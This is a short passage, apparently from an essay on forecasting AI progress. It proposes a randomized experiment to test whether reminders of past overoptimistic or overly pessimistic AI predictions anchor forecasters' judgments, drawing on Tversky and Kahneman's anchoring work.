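A direct test, which none of the studies described here ran, would randomly divide forecasters into groups before asking them all the same question. One group could first be reminded of 75 years of overoptimistic AI predictions, another of the tests that AI had passed years ahead of forecasts, and a third of neither. Everyone would need access to the full record, so that the reminders, like the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, added no information. Any lasting difference between the groups would then be due to anchoring.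 If the question resolved within a year or two, the researchers could also see which reminder had made the forecasts worse.
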